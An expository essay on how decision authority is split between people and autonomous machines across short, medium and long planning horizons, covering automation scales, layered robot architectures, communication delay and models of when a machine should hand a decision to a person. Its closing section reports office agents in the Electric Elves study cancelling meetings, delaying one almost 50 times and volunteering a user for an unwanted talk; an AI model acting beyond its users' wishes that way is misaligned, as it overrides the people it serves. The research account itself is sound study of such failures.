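# How much independent action to grant autonomous machines while people keep control of short, medium and long planning

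## Planning horizons, decision authority and the ways to divide them

Robots, driverless vehicles and spacecraft make many decisions without a person, and the people who build, run and regulate them have to settle which decisions a machine may make. The answer can differ within one machine, because some of its decisions cover a much longer period than others. When a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless taxi, the car brakes within a fraction of a second. When a parked van blocks the lane, the car moves over, which takes perhaps five seconds. Its choice of route to the station determines where it drives for the next twenty minutes. Months before the passenger booked, the operating company decided which streets the service may use, at what hours and in what weather, and a regulator may have had to agree.

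A planning horizon is how far ahead a decision or plan reaches. Short-horizon decisions cover the control of present movement, over seconds or less. Medium-horizon decisions cover the choice and order of steps within a task, over seconds to about a day. Long-horizon decisions cover the choice of tasks, goals and limits, over days to years. So the car's braking is a short-horizon decision, the lane and the route are medium-horizon, and the choice of streets is long-horizon. The passenger's choice of destination is harder to classify because it sets the car's task, as a long-horizon decision would, but binds the car for only twenty minutes. A decision's subject usually matches how far ahead it reaches, but when it doesn't, a description of who controls what needs to give both.

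Driving researchers have used a similar division for decades. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided a driver's work into an operational level (steering and braking, mostly without thought), a tactical level (manoeuvres such as overtaking or turning at a junction) and a strategic level (whether to travel, by what means and by which route). These levels do not match the planning horizons defined above. Michon treats route choice as strategic, but here it is a medium-horizon decision. Swerving round a cyclist is tactical because it is a manoeuvre, and pressing the brake pedal is operational, though both take only a second or two. Michon's scheme also leaves out the decision about which streets a fleet may use, because he was describing a driver.

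The mismatch matters in practice because the best-known scale of vehicle automation is based on the same vocabulary. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), which defines the "levels" of self-driving, excludes strategic matters (whether, when and where to travel) from the driving task that the levels measure, so a car can reach the highest level with no authority over where it goes.

### Ability and authority

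Decision authority is the right to make a decision that takes effect. It differs from the ability to make the decision well, though the word "autonomy" is used for both. *Coactive Design*, a paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues on teams of people and robots, separates self-sufficiency, the degree to which a machine can take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside constraint. Unmanned aircraft illustrate the difference. Engineers first worked on stable flight and on following waypoints. Once the aircraft could do both, the question became what their operators were willing to let them do alone. Self-sufficiency and self-directedness also depend on the task. For example, a robot may navigate by itself in an office but nowhere else.

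*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale for satellites that gives an unusually clear example of ability without authority. At Level 2, the onboard software can identify a fault, forecast the risk and devise a remedy, but controllers on the ground must start any action. At Level 3, the spacecraft may carry out the remedy without approval. The fault-handling software could be identical at both levels, with only its permission to act changing.

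The opposite case, in which someone has authority but doesn't exercise it, is more familiar. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the roles of person and machine by the design of the system, not by what either one actually does. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, and so is formally in control. People "keep control" of a machine only if they have the right to decide and are in a position to use it.

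In engineering, autonomous machines normally pursue goals they are given rather than choosing their own. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals its operators assign. The definition has a gap because it also allows the goals to come from another system that communicates with the machine, without requiring that a person set them originally.

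### What a grant of authority can look like

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, ranks the ways to divide control between a person and a computer in ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and chooses whether to do so at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

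For most purposes six forms are enough. The examples here are invented.

| What the person does | Level on the ten-level scale | How it might look in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1 | A distant driver steers the car out of a blocked junction |
| Chooses among options | 2–4 | The passenger picks one of three routes |
| Approves | 5 | The car proposes to cross a solid line around a fallen tree and waits for a yes |
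| Can veto | 6 | The car will stop round the corner unless the passenger objects within ten seconds |
| Hears afterwards | 7–9 | Staff read in the log that the car braked hard |
| Only sets limits | none of its own | The company bars its cars from a street |

The last form, setting a limit, has no level because the scale describes one decision at a time, but a limit governs thousands of decisions in advance. The person who set it will never hear about most of them. Setting a limit is a long-horizon command that leaves the machine free to make shorter-horizon decisions within that limit.

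Not every way of dividing authority is available at every planning horizon. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres each second. If a person needs a second and a half to notice a warning and react, the car has already travelled 21 metres, so a right to veto its braking is useless. A person can easily veto a twenty-minute route, and people can spend weeks debating the choice of a service area.

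### Sharing decisions during operation

Sheridan's work also gave engineers the idea of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while the machine carries out the steps and reports back. Its great attraction is that it tolerates delay. A sound signal takes about two seconds to travel three kilometres through sea water, so a person steering a robot arm over such a link is always correcting a position the arm has already left. Under supervisory control, the machine makes the fast corrections, and the delay slows only the person's assigning and checking of work.

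Johnson and colleagues describe the original form of supervisory control as fixing the division of tasks between person and machine beforehand. Designers soon found this too rigid, because which of them performs a task better may change with the time and the situation. Adjustable autonomy, also called sliding or variable autonomy, lets the machine's share of decisions change during operation. Passing a decision from machine to person or back is called a transfer of control, and either side may start it. If only the person can start a transfer, they have to keep watching, but letting the machine start one requires it to detect when it can't handle a task, which can be as hard as the task itself.

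A transfer of control can cover only part of a job. One early design, Terrence Fong's "collaborative control", let a robot ask a person about what it was seeing and carry on if no answer came. Road vehicles now have a comparable distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person takes over one medium-horizon decision by answering the vehicle's question or suggesting a path, while the vehicle does the driving. In remote driving, the person also takes over the short horizon by steering, braking or accelerating directly, so the delay of the link affects the steering again. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision of the standard added terms for remote support.

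### Limits set in advance

The main way to set limits on automated road vehicles is to define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. According to University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and responds by either handing back to a human driver or reaching a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, the remedy may be to narrow the domain, which lets people reduce the machine's authority without changing its driving software.

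The AVSC, a vehicle-industry safety consortium, has published a common vocabulary for describing such domains to authorities and the public. It is intended for company-run fleets that need no human intervention inside the domain. People set the boundary and machines drive within it, but the machines also have to judge when they have reached it. If the company forbids driving in dense fog, for example, the car has to notice that the fog has become dense, so the long-horizon limit is only as reliable as the car's judgement on the road.

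When a vehicle cannot go on, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The 2016 edition of the SAE standard treats the response to a failure, or to leaving the operating domain, as a separate function from driving, because a system that can do all the driving may still be unable to reach this condition. That ability separates SAE's Level 4 from Level 3. A Level 3 car prompts a person to take over, and if the person fails to respond, it may only stop in its lane. A Level 4 car must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

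The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. A car on the hard shoulder and a car in the middle lane of a dark motorway have both stopped, but the first is safer. Stopping is a safe default only for machines that can safely stand still, and this also matters when a person stops the machine. In the NIST glossary, an operator's emergency stop cuts power to all moving parts, overrides every other control and holds until the operator resets it. An unmanned aircraft may have such a button only for use on the ground, since in flight it needs a prepared procedure instead.

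### The scales, and why one number fails

The ten levels of 1978 treat a decision as a single unit. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided it into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. This division helps describe remote assistance, in which the car gathers the images, works out that a tree blocks the road and later drives the new path, but a person chooses the action. On the older scale the same episode would count only as approval or choice among options, which leaves out the large amount of work the machine did before and after the choice.

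SAE's six levels run from no driving automation (0) through driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3) and high (4) to full driving automation (5). They apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can operate at different levels at different times. The levels cover only systems that drive on a sustained basis, which excludes automatic emergency braking because it intervenes briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The exclusion is reasonable for a classification of driver roles, but it means that a Level 0 car may already have authority over one of the most consequential short-horizon decisions in driving.

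NIST's scale for unmanned systems comes closest to including the planning horizon. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates a machine from 0 to 10 on three axes: mission complexity, difficulty of surroundings and independence from people. On the independence axis, remote control sits at 0. Around levels 1 to 3, the person makes the decisions, supplies waypoints and spends 66 to 95 per cent of the time interacting with the machine. Around levels 4 to 6, the person approves decisions and supplies tactical goals, and interaction takes 36 to 65 per cent of the time. Around levels 7 to 9, the machine informs people, who supply strategic goals, and interaction takes 6 to 35 per cent of the time. At level 10, interaction approaches zero.

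So people hand over waypoints first, then tactical goals, and keep strategic goals longest. But the bands combine three things that can vary separately: the planning horizon at which the human contributes, whether the human decides, approves or is only informed, and how much time this takes. For example, a person might supply only strategic goals and still spend all day watching the machine.

The NIST working group generally agreed that a single overall index was too simple, and greyed it out in its own diagram. In the group's example, machines could score 5, 5 and 5 on mission, surroundings and independence, or 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6. Each set of scores totals 15, and the group left open whether that total means anything.

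A single rating of a machine's authority can mislead as well as lose detail. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a robotaxi might score near 10 for braking, perhaps 7 for its route and 1 for which streets it may use, because people decide that entirely. The average is 6, a human right of veto, which describes none of the three. In an ordinary ride-hailing service, software assigns the jobs, sets the prices and proposes the route while a human drives. The car is at Level 0 on SAE's scale, yet the software holds much of the authority over tasks and the person holds the short horizon, roughly the reverse of the robotaxi. A scale that runs from "human" to "machine" does not distinguish these arrangements unless it also records which decisions are being rated.

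Baker and Phillips's spacecraft levels have the same feature in a milder form. Level 3 combines two grants of authority because the craft acts on faults without approval but must submit mission-level plans to the ground. At Level 4 it executes those plans and reports, and at Level 5 it also sets the mission's parameters. The craft therefore gains authority over near horizons before far ones. That order may be sensible for satellites, but the ride-hailing case shows that it is not universal.

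### Control by time frame

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, raises another objection to levels of automation in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022). He argues that they make control zero-sum, so that every gain for automation must be a loss for the person. A programmable thermostat is the counterexample, because it switches the heating minute by minute and still gives its owner more control over the temperature of the house. The owner changes the settings by the hour or day for visitors and holidays, and switches from heating to cooling with the season. The machine has immediate control and the person has longer-term control, which Shneiderman calls "time frames of control".

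The same pattern appears in larger systems. Mars rovers steer around obstacles while controllers on Earth choose where to explore. In commercial aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the aircraft from minute to minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers schedule maintenance by the week.

The thermostat is a persuasive example partly because its goal is a single number, its owner can feel whether it has worked, and a bad hour wastes only a little gas. None of this is true of a car, which can do harm in a single second that no later change of settings will repair. Long-term control over a machine affects only its future behaviour.

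Shneiderman's list of driving tasks also shows that the planning horizon alone does not determine whether a person or a machine should handle a task. Lane following and parking, which have short horizons, go largely to the machine, and route selection, which has a longer one, goes mostly to the person. But Shneiderman reserves encounters with emergency vehicles entirely for the human driver, even though they unfold in seconds, because the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. A robotaxi has no human driver on board, so its operator must either make the car capable of handling these encounters or find a remote person very quickly.

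### What the choice trades off

A machine's speed gives it an advantage over short planning horizons but matters little over long ones. It is harder to say whether the machine or the person will judge better, because that depends on how closely the situation resembles those engineers prepared the machine for, and on whether the person is tired, distracted or too trusting, all dangers that Shneiderman lists.

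Workload also limits how many decisions people can keep for themselves. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without a person's attention, and fan-out is the number of robots that one person can look after at once. The NIST percentages give a rough idea of fan-out. A machine that needs its operator 66 per cent of the time occupies that person fully. At 6 per cent, one person could in principle look after sixteen machines, provided that no two needed help at once. Each extra decision that people reserve for themselves reduces that number and, past some point, the care that each decision gets.

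Accountability raises the question of which person is in control. Shneiderman asks whether designers should stop cars from going more than 20 miles an hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives, but it would also stop a parent from rushing an injured child to hospital at that speed. A human decides either way, but the designer's long-horizon decision would take a short-horizon one away from the driver. If the child dies, it is not obvious that the driver should be held accountable. Mistakes can also be hard to correct at both short and long horizons. A wrong movement may be irreversible within a second, while a badly chosen goal leaves time for correction but may go unnoticed for months.

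Evidence on these trade-offs is stronger for some horizons than for others. Engineering theory and formal models can establish what follows from a given delay, error rate or burden of asking for help, but not whether a real car or crew matches those figures. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as how much warning a driver gets before having to take over. But they are short, and volunteers in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so the results are far more informative about the short and medium horizons than the long one. The operating records of Mars rovers and driverless taxis cover years of real work but include no matched group in which people kept more of the decisions. Accident reports can show that a particular division of authority can fail, and how, but not how often. Legal rules establish who may decide and who must answer for the decision, but they don't show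 that the arrangement is safe. There is hardly any record of machines setting their own course over years, and the case for restricting such machines rests mainly on argument.

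## Why robots plan in layers, and where a person can enter

Until about 1985, most researchers expected a mobile robot to sense its surroundings, plan a course of action and then carry it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And when a step had an unexpected result, the robot went on to the next step even though the plan no longer fit the situation, and researchers had to chase it to press the emergency stop.

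In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed Subsumption, a control system that connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours and used no plans. Robots of this kind moved quickly and avoided collisions. But the most capable of them, a soda-can collector named Herbert, was very unreliable, and Gat knew of no record of Herbert finishing its task without a fault. Tooth, a small 1989 robot that fetched coffee cups, was reliable but could do nothing else unless someone rewrote its program.

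Three groups then arrived more or less separately at the same design: a fast feedback controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer to connect them. Gat thinks there is a good reason for having three parts, based on what each one stores. The controller stores almost nothing, because stored information can go out of date. The sequencer stores a record of what has happened so far, and the planner stores predictions. If a prediction is wrong, the controller is still reading the sensors and can keep the robot from hitting a wall.

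### The three tiers of 3T

One of these designs became 3T, named for its three tiers. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (1995) explain it in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* using the example of a robot that maintains a space station. A supervisor gives the robot a goal for the day, to inspect and repair equipment at several sites. The planner turns the goal into a partly ordered list of tasks: go to the camera site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach. The planner passes each task to the sequencer, which holds a library of routines with alternative methods. The routine for attaching, for instance, uses a magnet if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't.

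The sequencer then switches on the skills that the method needs, such as flying to a set of coordinates. Skills make up the fast tier and run as closed loops between sensors and motors. One example is obstacle avoidance, which must react before a planner could respond. The sequencer also switches on monitors that watch for particular events. When a monitor detects that the docking arm has lined up with the site, the sequencer records the arrival and ends the routine, and the planner starts the next task.

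When a lower tier can't fully handle a failure, the tier above responds. In a simulation, users disabled the robot's arms and grippers while it worked. The sequencer handled simple faults, such as one failed arm, and the planner adjusted the later schedule for the time lost. After worse failures the planner abandoned a whole site, and after enough of them it sent the robot back to its dock. This works only if the lower tiers detect that something has gone wrong. Gat advises writing skills that always detect their own failure, because it is impossible to write skills that never fail on a real robot.

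The skills run on a cycle of milliseconds, the sequencer on tenths of a second and the planner on seconds to tens of seconds. These figures are how long each tier takes to compute, not how far ahead it plans. The planner may spend ten seconds on a schedule that covers the day.

### Where a person can enter

Each tier accepts a different kind of instruction, so a person can enter each one in a different way. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, matches five ways of working with a robot to places in the structure.

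| Way of working | What the person does | Where the instruction enters |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming | Gives the robot goals, as to any other team member | Planner |
| Supervision | Watches constantly, and can stop the robot or rearrange its tasks | Sequencer |
| Traded control | Takes over a difficult subtask, then hands control back | Sequencer and skills |
| Guidance | Directs the robot throughout, while it avoids obstacles or grasps by itself | Skills |
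| Teleoperation | Controls every movement | Motors, bypassing all three tiers |

A person who enters at a lower tier gains more immediate control but leaves the upper tiers with incorrect information about the world. In one simulated task, the robot was to pick up a light with its left arm. The user took over the grasp and mistakenly commanded the right arm, which picked up a fire extinguisher. The sequencer was still monitoring for a left-arm grasp, so it waited until the user corrected the error. It also scanned the other arms after any human grasp, so it registered the extinguisher, which the robot later put away. This worked because a programmer had foreseen the mistake and written the scan. If the person forgot to tighten a fastener, the program would need a separate check to detect it, or the person would have to report it.

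Bonasso and colleagues had a practical reason to place human intervention above the skills. Changing a skill meant recompiling it and often shutting down the whole robot, whereas an operator could change the sequencer's routines while the robot ran. On a two-armed test rig, a supervisor could use the sequencer to restart the skills after a hardware fault and then resume the routine, which was critical to completing several missions.

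### Albus's hierarchy of horizons

James Albus, an engineer at NIST, divided control more finely, and by time. His *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* sets out seven levels for an army vehicle. Each level plans roughly ten times further ahead than the one below it, at about a tenth of the resolution. The map sizes in the table come from a later paper, *RCS*, by Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff (2004).

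| Level | Plans ahead | Replans | Map | What it plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.05 s | every 0.005 s | none | Output to one motor |
| Primitive | 0.5 s | every 0.05 s | 5 m | Steering and speed |
| Subsystem | 5 s | every 0.5 s | 50 m | A path clear of obstacles |
| Vehicle | about 1 min | every 5 s | 500 m | Tasks on the objects that matter now |
| Section | 10 min | less often | 5 km | Tasks involving nearby objects |
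| Platoon | 2 h | less often | 50 km | Tasks involving distant objects |
| Battalion | 24 h | less often | 500 km | The day's schedule |

Albus and colleagues also applied the scheme to ordinary driving. Before the vehicle overtakes, one level checks that passing is legal, that the weather and the road allow it, and that no oncoming car is too close. It then orders a change to the left lane, and later a change back. The levels beneath it turn each order into a trajectory and the trajectory into steering and speed.

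The bottom two levels handle short-horizon control, the other five handle the medium horizon, and none is set aside for the long horizon. Above all seven levels, Albus puts a human commander with a staff, who decides what kind of operations to conduct, under what rules of engagement, and which values should set the priorities. NIST's *4-D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Demo III* (1997) gives the aim as "supervised autonomy", a form of supervisory control in which people issue mission-level commands.

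Albus also allows an operator interface at every level, through which a person can give commands, override behaviour or switch to teleoperation. At the lowest level this can only be for testing and maintenance, since nobody can veto a plan that lasts a twentieth of a second. When Albus wrote, engineers had built only the lowest three levels more or less in full. Vehicles with those levels regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields and trails without human help. These runs are good evidence for layering the control of movement, but they provide no evidence about the day-long schedules.

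### What delay does to human control

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. A signal takes half a second to reach a remote operator and return, and the operator needs two seconds to understand the scene and decide. Before the decision takes effect, the car covers

15 × (0.5 + 2) = 37.5 metres,

and only then does it begin to brake. The link accounts for 7.5 metres of this and the person for 30, so a perfect network would save only a fifth. Onboard software that reacts in a tenth of a second uses up 1.5 metres.

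The half second is realistic. In the experiments for *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), signals over a real wireless network took about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 back. The two seconds are an assumption. An operator who was already watching might need less, and one who had not been watching and had to work out why the car asked for help would probably need much more.

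Direct steering suffers at much shorter delays than this. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers drive a simulated robot by joystick with delays of up to half a second. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed and brain activity did not change significantly between 400 and 500. With ten people, that may only mean that the study was too small to detect a change. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a combined lag of up to 750 milliseconds from the network and the steering mechanism, and describes its system as safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, with that lag, the car travels about four metres before the wheels respond fully.

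The harm from delay also depends on whether the surroundings change in the meantime. In *ExtremControl* (2026), researchers added delay to a system in which a humanoid robot copies an operator's movements. The share of ping-pong balls the robot returned fell from 80 to 20 per cent. It could still stack cubes, because they stay where they are, but this took 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6.

A person can therefore keep control of a decision only if the signal delay and the thinking time together are shorter than the time the choice stays open. A signal's round trip to the Moon takes a few seconds, according to *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*. Mars can be as far as 250 million miles away, according to NASA, and a command travelling at the speed of light takes about 22 minutes to get there. A rover moving at 4 centimetres a second would cover more than 100 metres before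 it received an answer to its picture of a boulder. But it can stop and wait, because the boulder will still be there. Delay makes step-by-step human control slow on Mars, whereas on a road it makes such control impossible. The rover's onboard driving software exists largely to save the time lost to waiting.

### How far ahead a plan is worth making

Even with no signal delay, uncertainty limits how far ahead a machine can usefully plan. Gunderson and Martin call the point beyond which further planning is worthless the "effective planning horizon". A simple model shows how close it can be. If each step of a plan turns out as predicted with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a plan of *n* steps holds up with probability *pⁿ*. At 95 per cent per step, a ten-step plan has a 60 per cent chance of holding up, and a 14-step plan is more likely to fail than to hold up. At 99 per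 cent per step, a plan becomes more likely to fail once it reaches 69 steps.

Real steps aren't independent, since one wrong map can spoil many of them. But many failures can be repaired, which is a large part of the case for a sequencer. If the sequencer can fix half of the failed steps without calling on the planner, the failure rate per step falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and a plan can run to 27 steps instead of 13 and still be more likely to succeed than fail.

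Engineers also design robots to replan at intervals and carry out only the first part of each plan. In Albus's hierarchy, the vehicle replaces its five-second path every half second, so at 10 metres a second it drives only about 5 metres of each 50-metre path. A person who approves one of these paths is mostly approving movements that the vehicle may never make. The approval therefore has to cover something that stays the same when the vehicle replans, such as the destination or an area it must stay out of.

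Near-term plans must still leave enough resources for distant goals. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, describe Remote Agent, NASA software for running a spacecraft. It accepts a list of goals that may span several years, divides the mission into periods of perhaps two weeks, and plans only the next period in detail. It also sets aside the fuel that later periods will need, without having to predict how it will use that fuel.

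### Why machines near, people far is too simple

Given delay and uncertainty, a sensible default is for machines to handle the short horizon and people the long one. This default assumes that quick decisions have brief consequences, but Dorais and colleagues report a NASA simulation in which one did not. A spacecraft fires its main engine to enter orbit around Saturn, and the engine overheats. The software shuts it down immediately to prevent damage, which leaves the craft in danger of flying past the planet. People on Earth are too far away to advise, so the software starts a backup engine that it had prepared in advance. The shutdown took moments but could have ended a mission of many years. People can influence such a decision only beforehand, for example by requiring a backup to be ready before any burn starts.

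Smaller choices add up in the same way. Dorais and colleagues point out that on a Mars base, energy one machine uses now may be unavailable later for something more important. A controller with information only about its own task cannot account for this.

Controlling the long-term plan also gives a person little control if the goal is vague. Dorais and colleagues give the example of sending a rover out for ten days to find "interesting images and soil samples" and return safely, which they considered well beyond the rovers of the time. A rover that could follow this order would have to decide what was interesting and how much danger "safely" allowed. It would therefore make most of the important decisions, even though a person had nominally chosen the goal.

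A supervisor may have the authority to reject a robot's plan but lack the information to judge it. In the 3T simulation, manual operation displayed the sequencer's list of pending tasks and its record of the world, while autonomous operation hid both unless the user asked for them. By default, the user therefore saw less when supervising the work than when doing it. Johnson and colleagues cite research on a remote rover in which transparency became the biggest problem as autonomy increased.

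Johnson and colleagues object more generally that tasks depend on one another and can't simply be shared out. They use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a human activity and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Whoever gives up a task has to coordinate with whoever now does it. Much of this coordination, such as a colleague mentioning that they are running late, is optional in the sense that the job could go ahead without it.

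Their own evidence is slight, and they call the results preliminary. Twelve people, in teams of two to eight, collected coloured blocks from nine virtual rooms in a set order. No robots took part. About 60 per cent of the messages reported progress or where things were, and progress reports came to dominate as the required order grew more complicated. The objection still weakens the case for any design that only assigns each tier an owner. It is a weaker objection to layering itself, because a layered design can divide authority while sharing at least some knowledge of the task. Albus lets commands pass only between a superior and its subordinates, but allows information to pass between any two units. Kortenkamp and colleagues had the robot keep track of the human's steps as well as its own.

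### Robots that learn to plan and move

Programmers wrote 3T's skills and routines by hand. Many robots of 2025 and 2026 learn theirs from data, but several prominent ones still separate fast control from slow. Helix, which the humanoid robot maker Figure introduced in February 2025, has two neural networks. One interprets images and language seven to nine times a second, and the other controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released a month later, has a similar arrangement. The slower network in these systems runs at about the pace of 3T's sequencer, so planning over hours or days needs another layer above it. By contrast, π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a single network to produce first the next subtask in words and then the movements to carry it out.

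For a person who wants to intervene, the main change is in how the layers communicate. 3T's tiers exchanged readable statements, such as that the robot had arrived at the camera site, and an operator could inspect or correct them. In Helix, the slow network passes the fast one numbers whose meaning was learned in training, and no operator can read or edit them. People can still give an instruction at the top layer and stop the robot at the bottom. But they can't intervene between the layers, as they did to rescue several of 3T's missions, unless the designers build a new way to do so. The written subtasks of π0.5 could provide one, though the robot's movements may not match them. Intervening at the level of movement still works well, as *ExtremControl* demonstrates.

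A robot's architecture determines where a person can intervene, and calculations of speed and delay can rule out some interventions. Neither can show that a person who can intervene will notice the need to, or will judge better than the machine. Bonasso and colleagues describe their insights as qualitative. The one large quantitative difference they report is in the time programmers took to give a robot a new task, which has no bearing on safety. 3T can call for a person when a routine detects that it has failed, but it cannot weigh whether the answer is likely to be worth the interruption.

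## Models of when a machine should hand a decision to a person

A machine that can ask for help needs a way to judge whether the answer will be worth the wait. The person may choose better than the machine, but may also be busy, slow or out of reach. Early designs for adjustable autonomy relied on simple rules, such as asking whenever the machine was uncertain or a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe object in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that a machine following such rules commits to either acting alone or handing over the decision and waiting, with no plan if no answer comes.

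They instead propose a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps planned in advance. Some steps give the decision to a particular decider, usually with a time limit. Others gain time, for example by telling colleagues that a joint task will start later. H(5)A means that the agent (the machine) asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides itself. In a longer strategy, HDHA, the machine asks the human, arranges a delay (D), asks again, and only then decides itself.

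### What a strategy is worth

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies by expected utility, the average value of a strategy over all the ways it could turn out:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, over all times t from 0 onwards.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *t* is the time since the decision came up.
- *P(t)* is the probability density of a decision arriving at time *t*. The area under its curve up to any moment is the chance of having a decision by then.
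- *EQ(t)* is the expected quality of the choice made by whoever holds the decision at time *t*. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so a rare but disastrous mistake can pull it down a long way.
- *W(t)* is the total cost of having waited until time *t*. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline after which further delay does no more harm.

If the machine acts at once, the formula shrinks to EQ(0) − W(0), using the machine's own quality. If it asks a person first and takes the decision back at time *T*, the formula has two parts:

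EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers cases where the person answers in time. In the second part, S(T) is the chance that the person has not answered by time *T*, and EQ_A is the quality of the machine's choice.

Buying time changes the cost of waiting. Suppose that at time *Δ* the machine pays a price *C* to move the timetable back by *D* minutes. By a later time *t*, waiting has cost

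W(Δ) + [W(t − D) − W(Δ − D)] + C.

The machine can't undo the penalty for waiting that has already built up, W(Δ). From then on, though, the penalty grows only at the slower rate of *D* minutes earlier.

### A worked example

A delivery robot finds the usual door of a building locked and has to choose another. On average, a dispatcher's choice is worth 10 points and the robot's is worth 6. The dispatcher takes five minutes on average to reply, and the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the robot has already waited. Waiting *t* minutes subtracts 0.1*t*² points, because the robot's later deliveries fall further behind. The deadline is an hour away, too far to matter.

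If the robot acts alone, it gets 6 points. If it asks and waits for as long as it takes, it gets 10 points minus an average waiting cost of 5, which is worse than not asking. If it asks, waits four minutes and then chooses for itself, there is a 55 per cent chance of a reply in time, worth 9.57 points on average after the cost of waiting. In the other 45 per cent of cases the robot makes its own choice late, for 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 points. Altogether:

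0.55 × 9.57 + 0.45 × 4.4 ≈ 7.25 points.

So asking with a time limit is better than either acting alone or waiting indefinitely. The best limit for these numbers is four minutes. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute and each adds 4 points, so waiting gains an average of 0.8 points a minute. After *t* minutes, waiting also loses 0.2*t* points a minute, which equals the gain at four minutes.

The time limit helps only because each minute of waiting carries a larger penalty than the last. If the penalty were a steady half a point a minute, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the robot should leave the decision with the dispatcher for good. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when the penalty per minute and the chance of a reply are both constant, a machine that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

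Now suppose that after four minutes without a reply, the robot can tell its later customers to expect it four minutes late. This returns the robot to its starting position, where it can expect 7.25 points instead of 6, so the delay is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 1.25 points. But if the penalty for a second delay is no larger, that delay is worthwhile too, and so is every one after it. A rule that is sensible for one delay can therefore produce an absurd series of them, unless the penalty rises each time to reflect the customers' growing annoyance.

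The best strategy depends on how likely a person is to reply and how much harm waiting does. Scerri and colleagues show that arranging extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, since a person who answers quickly doesn't need it and one who rarely answers won't use it. They also generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible deciders, and in 70 per cent of them the best strategy was to hand the decision over more than once. When waiting did very little harm, the machine did best to give the decision to the best decider and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it usually did best to give that decider a brief chance to respond and then act.

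### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues tried the approach on office software. Their Electric Elves system, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each researcher a program called Friday that rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Its hardest regular decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but the other attendees might already be waiting in the meeting room before the user answered.

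The first version learned from its users. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and what the user wanted, then derived one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped, but round-the-clock use still produced some dramatic failures:

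- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered its user for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give.

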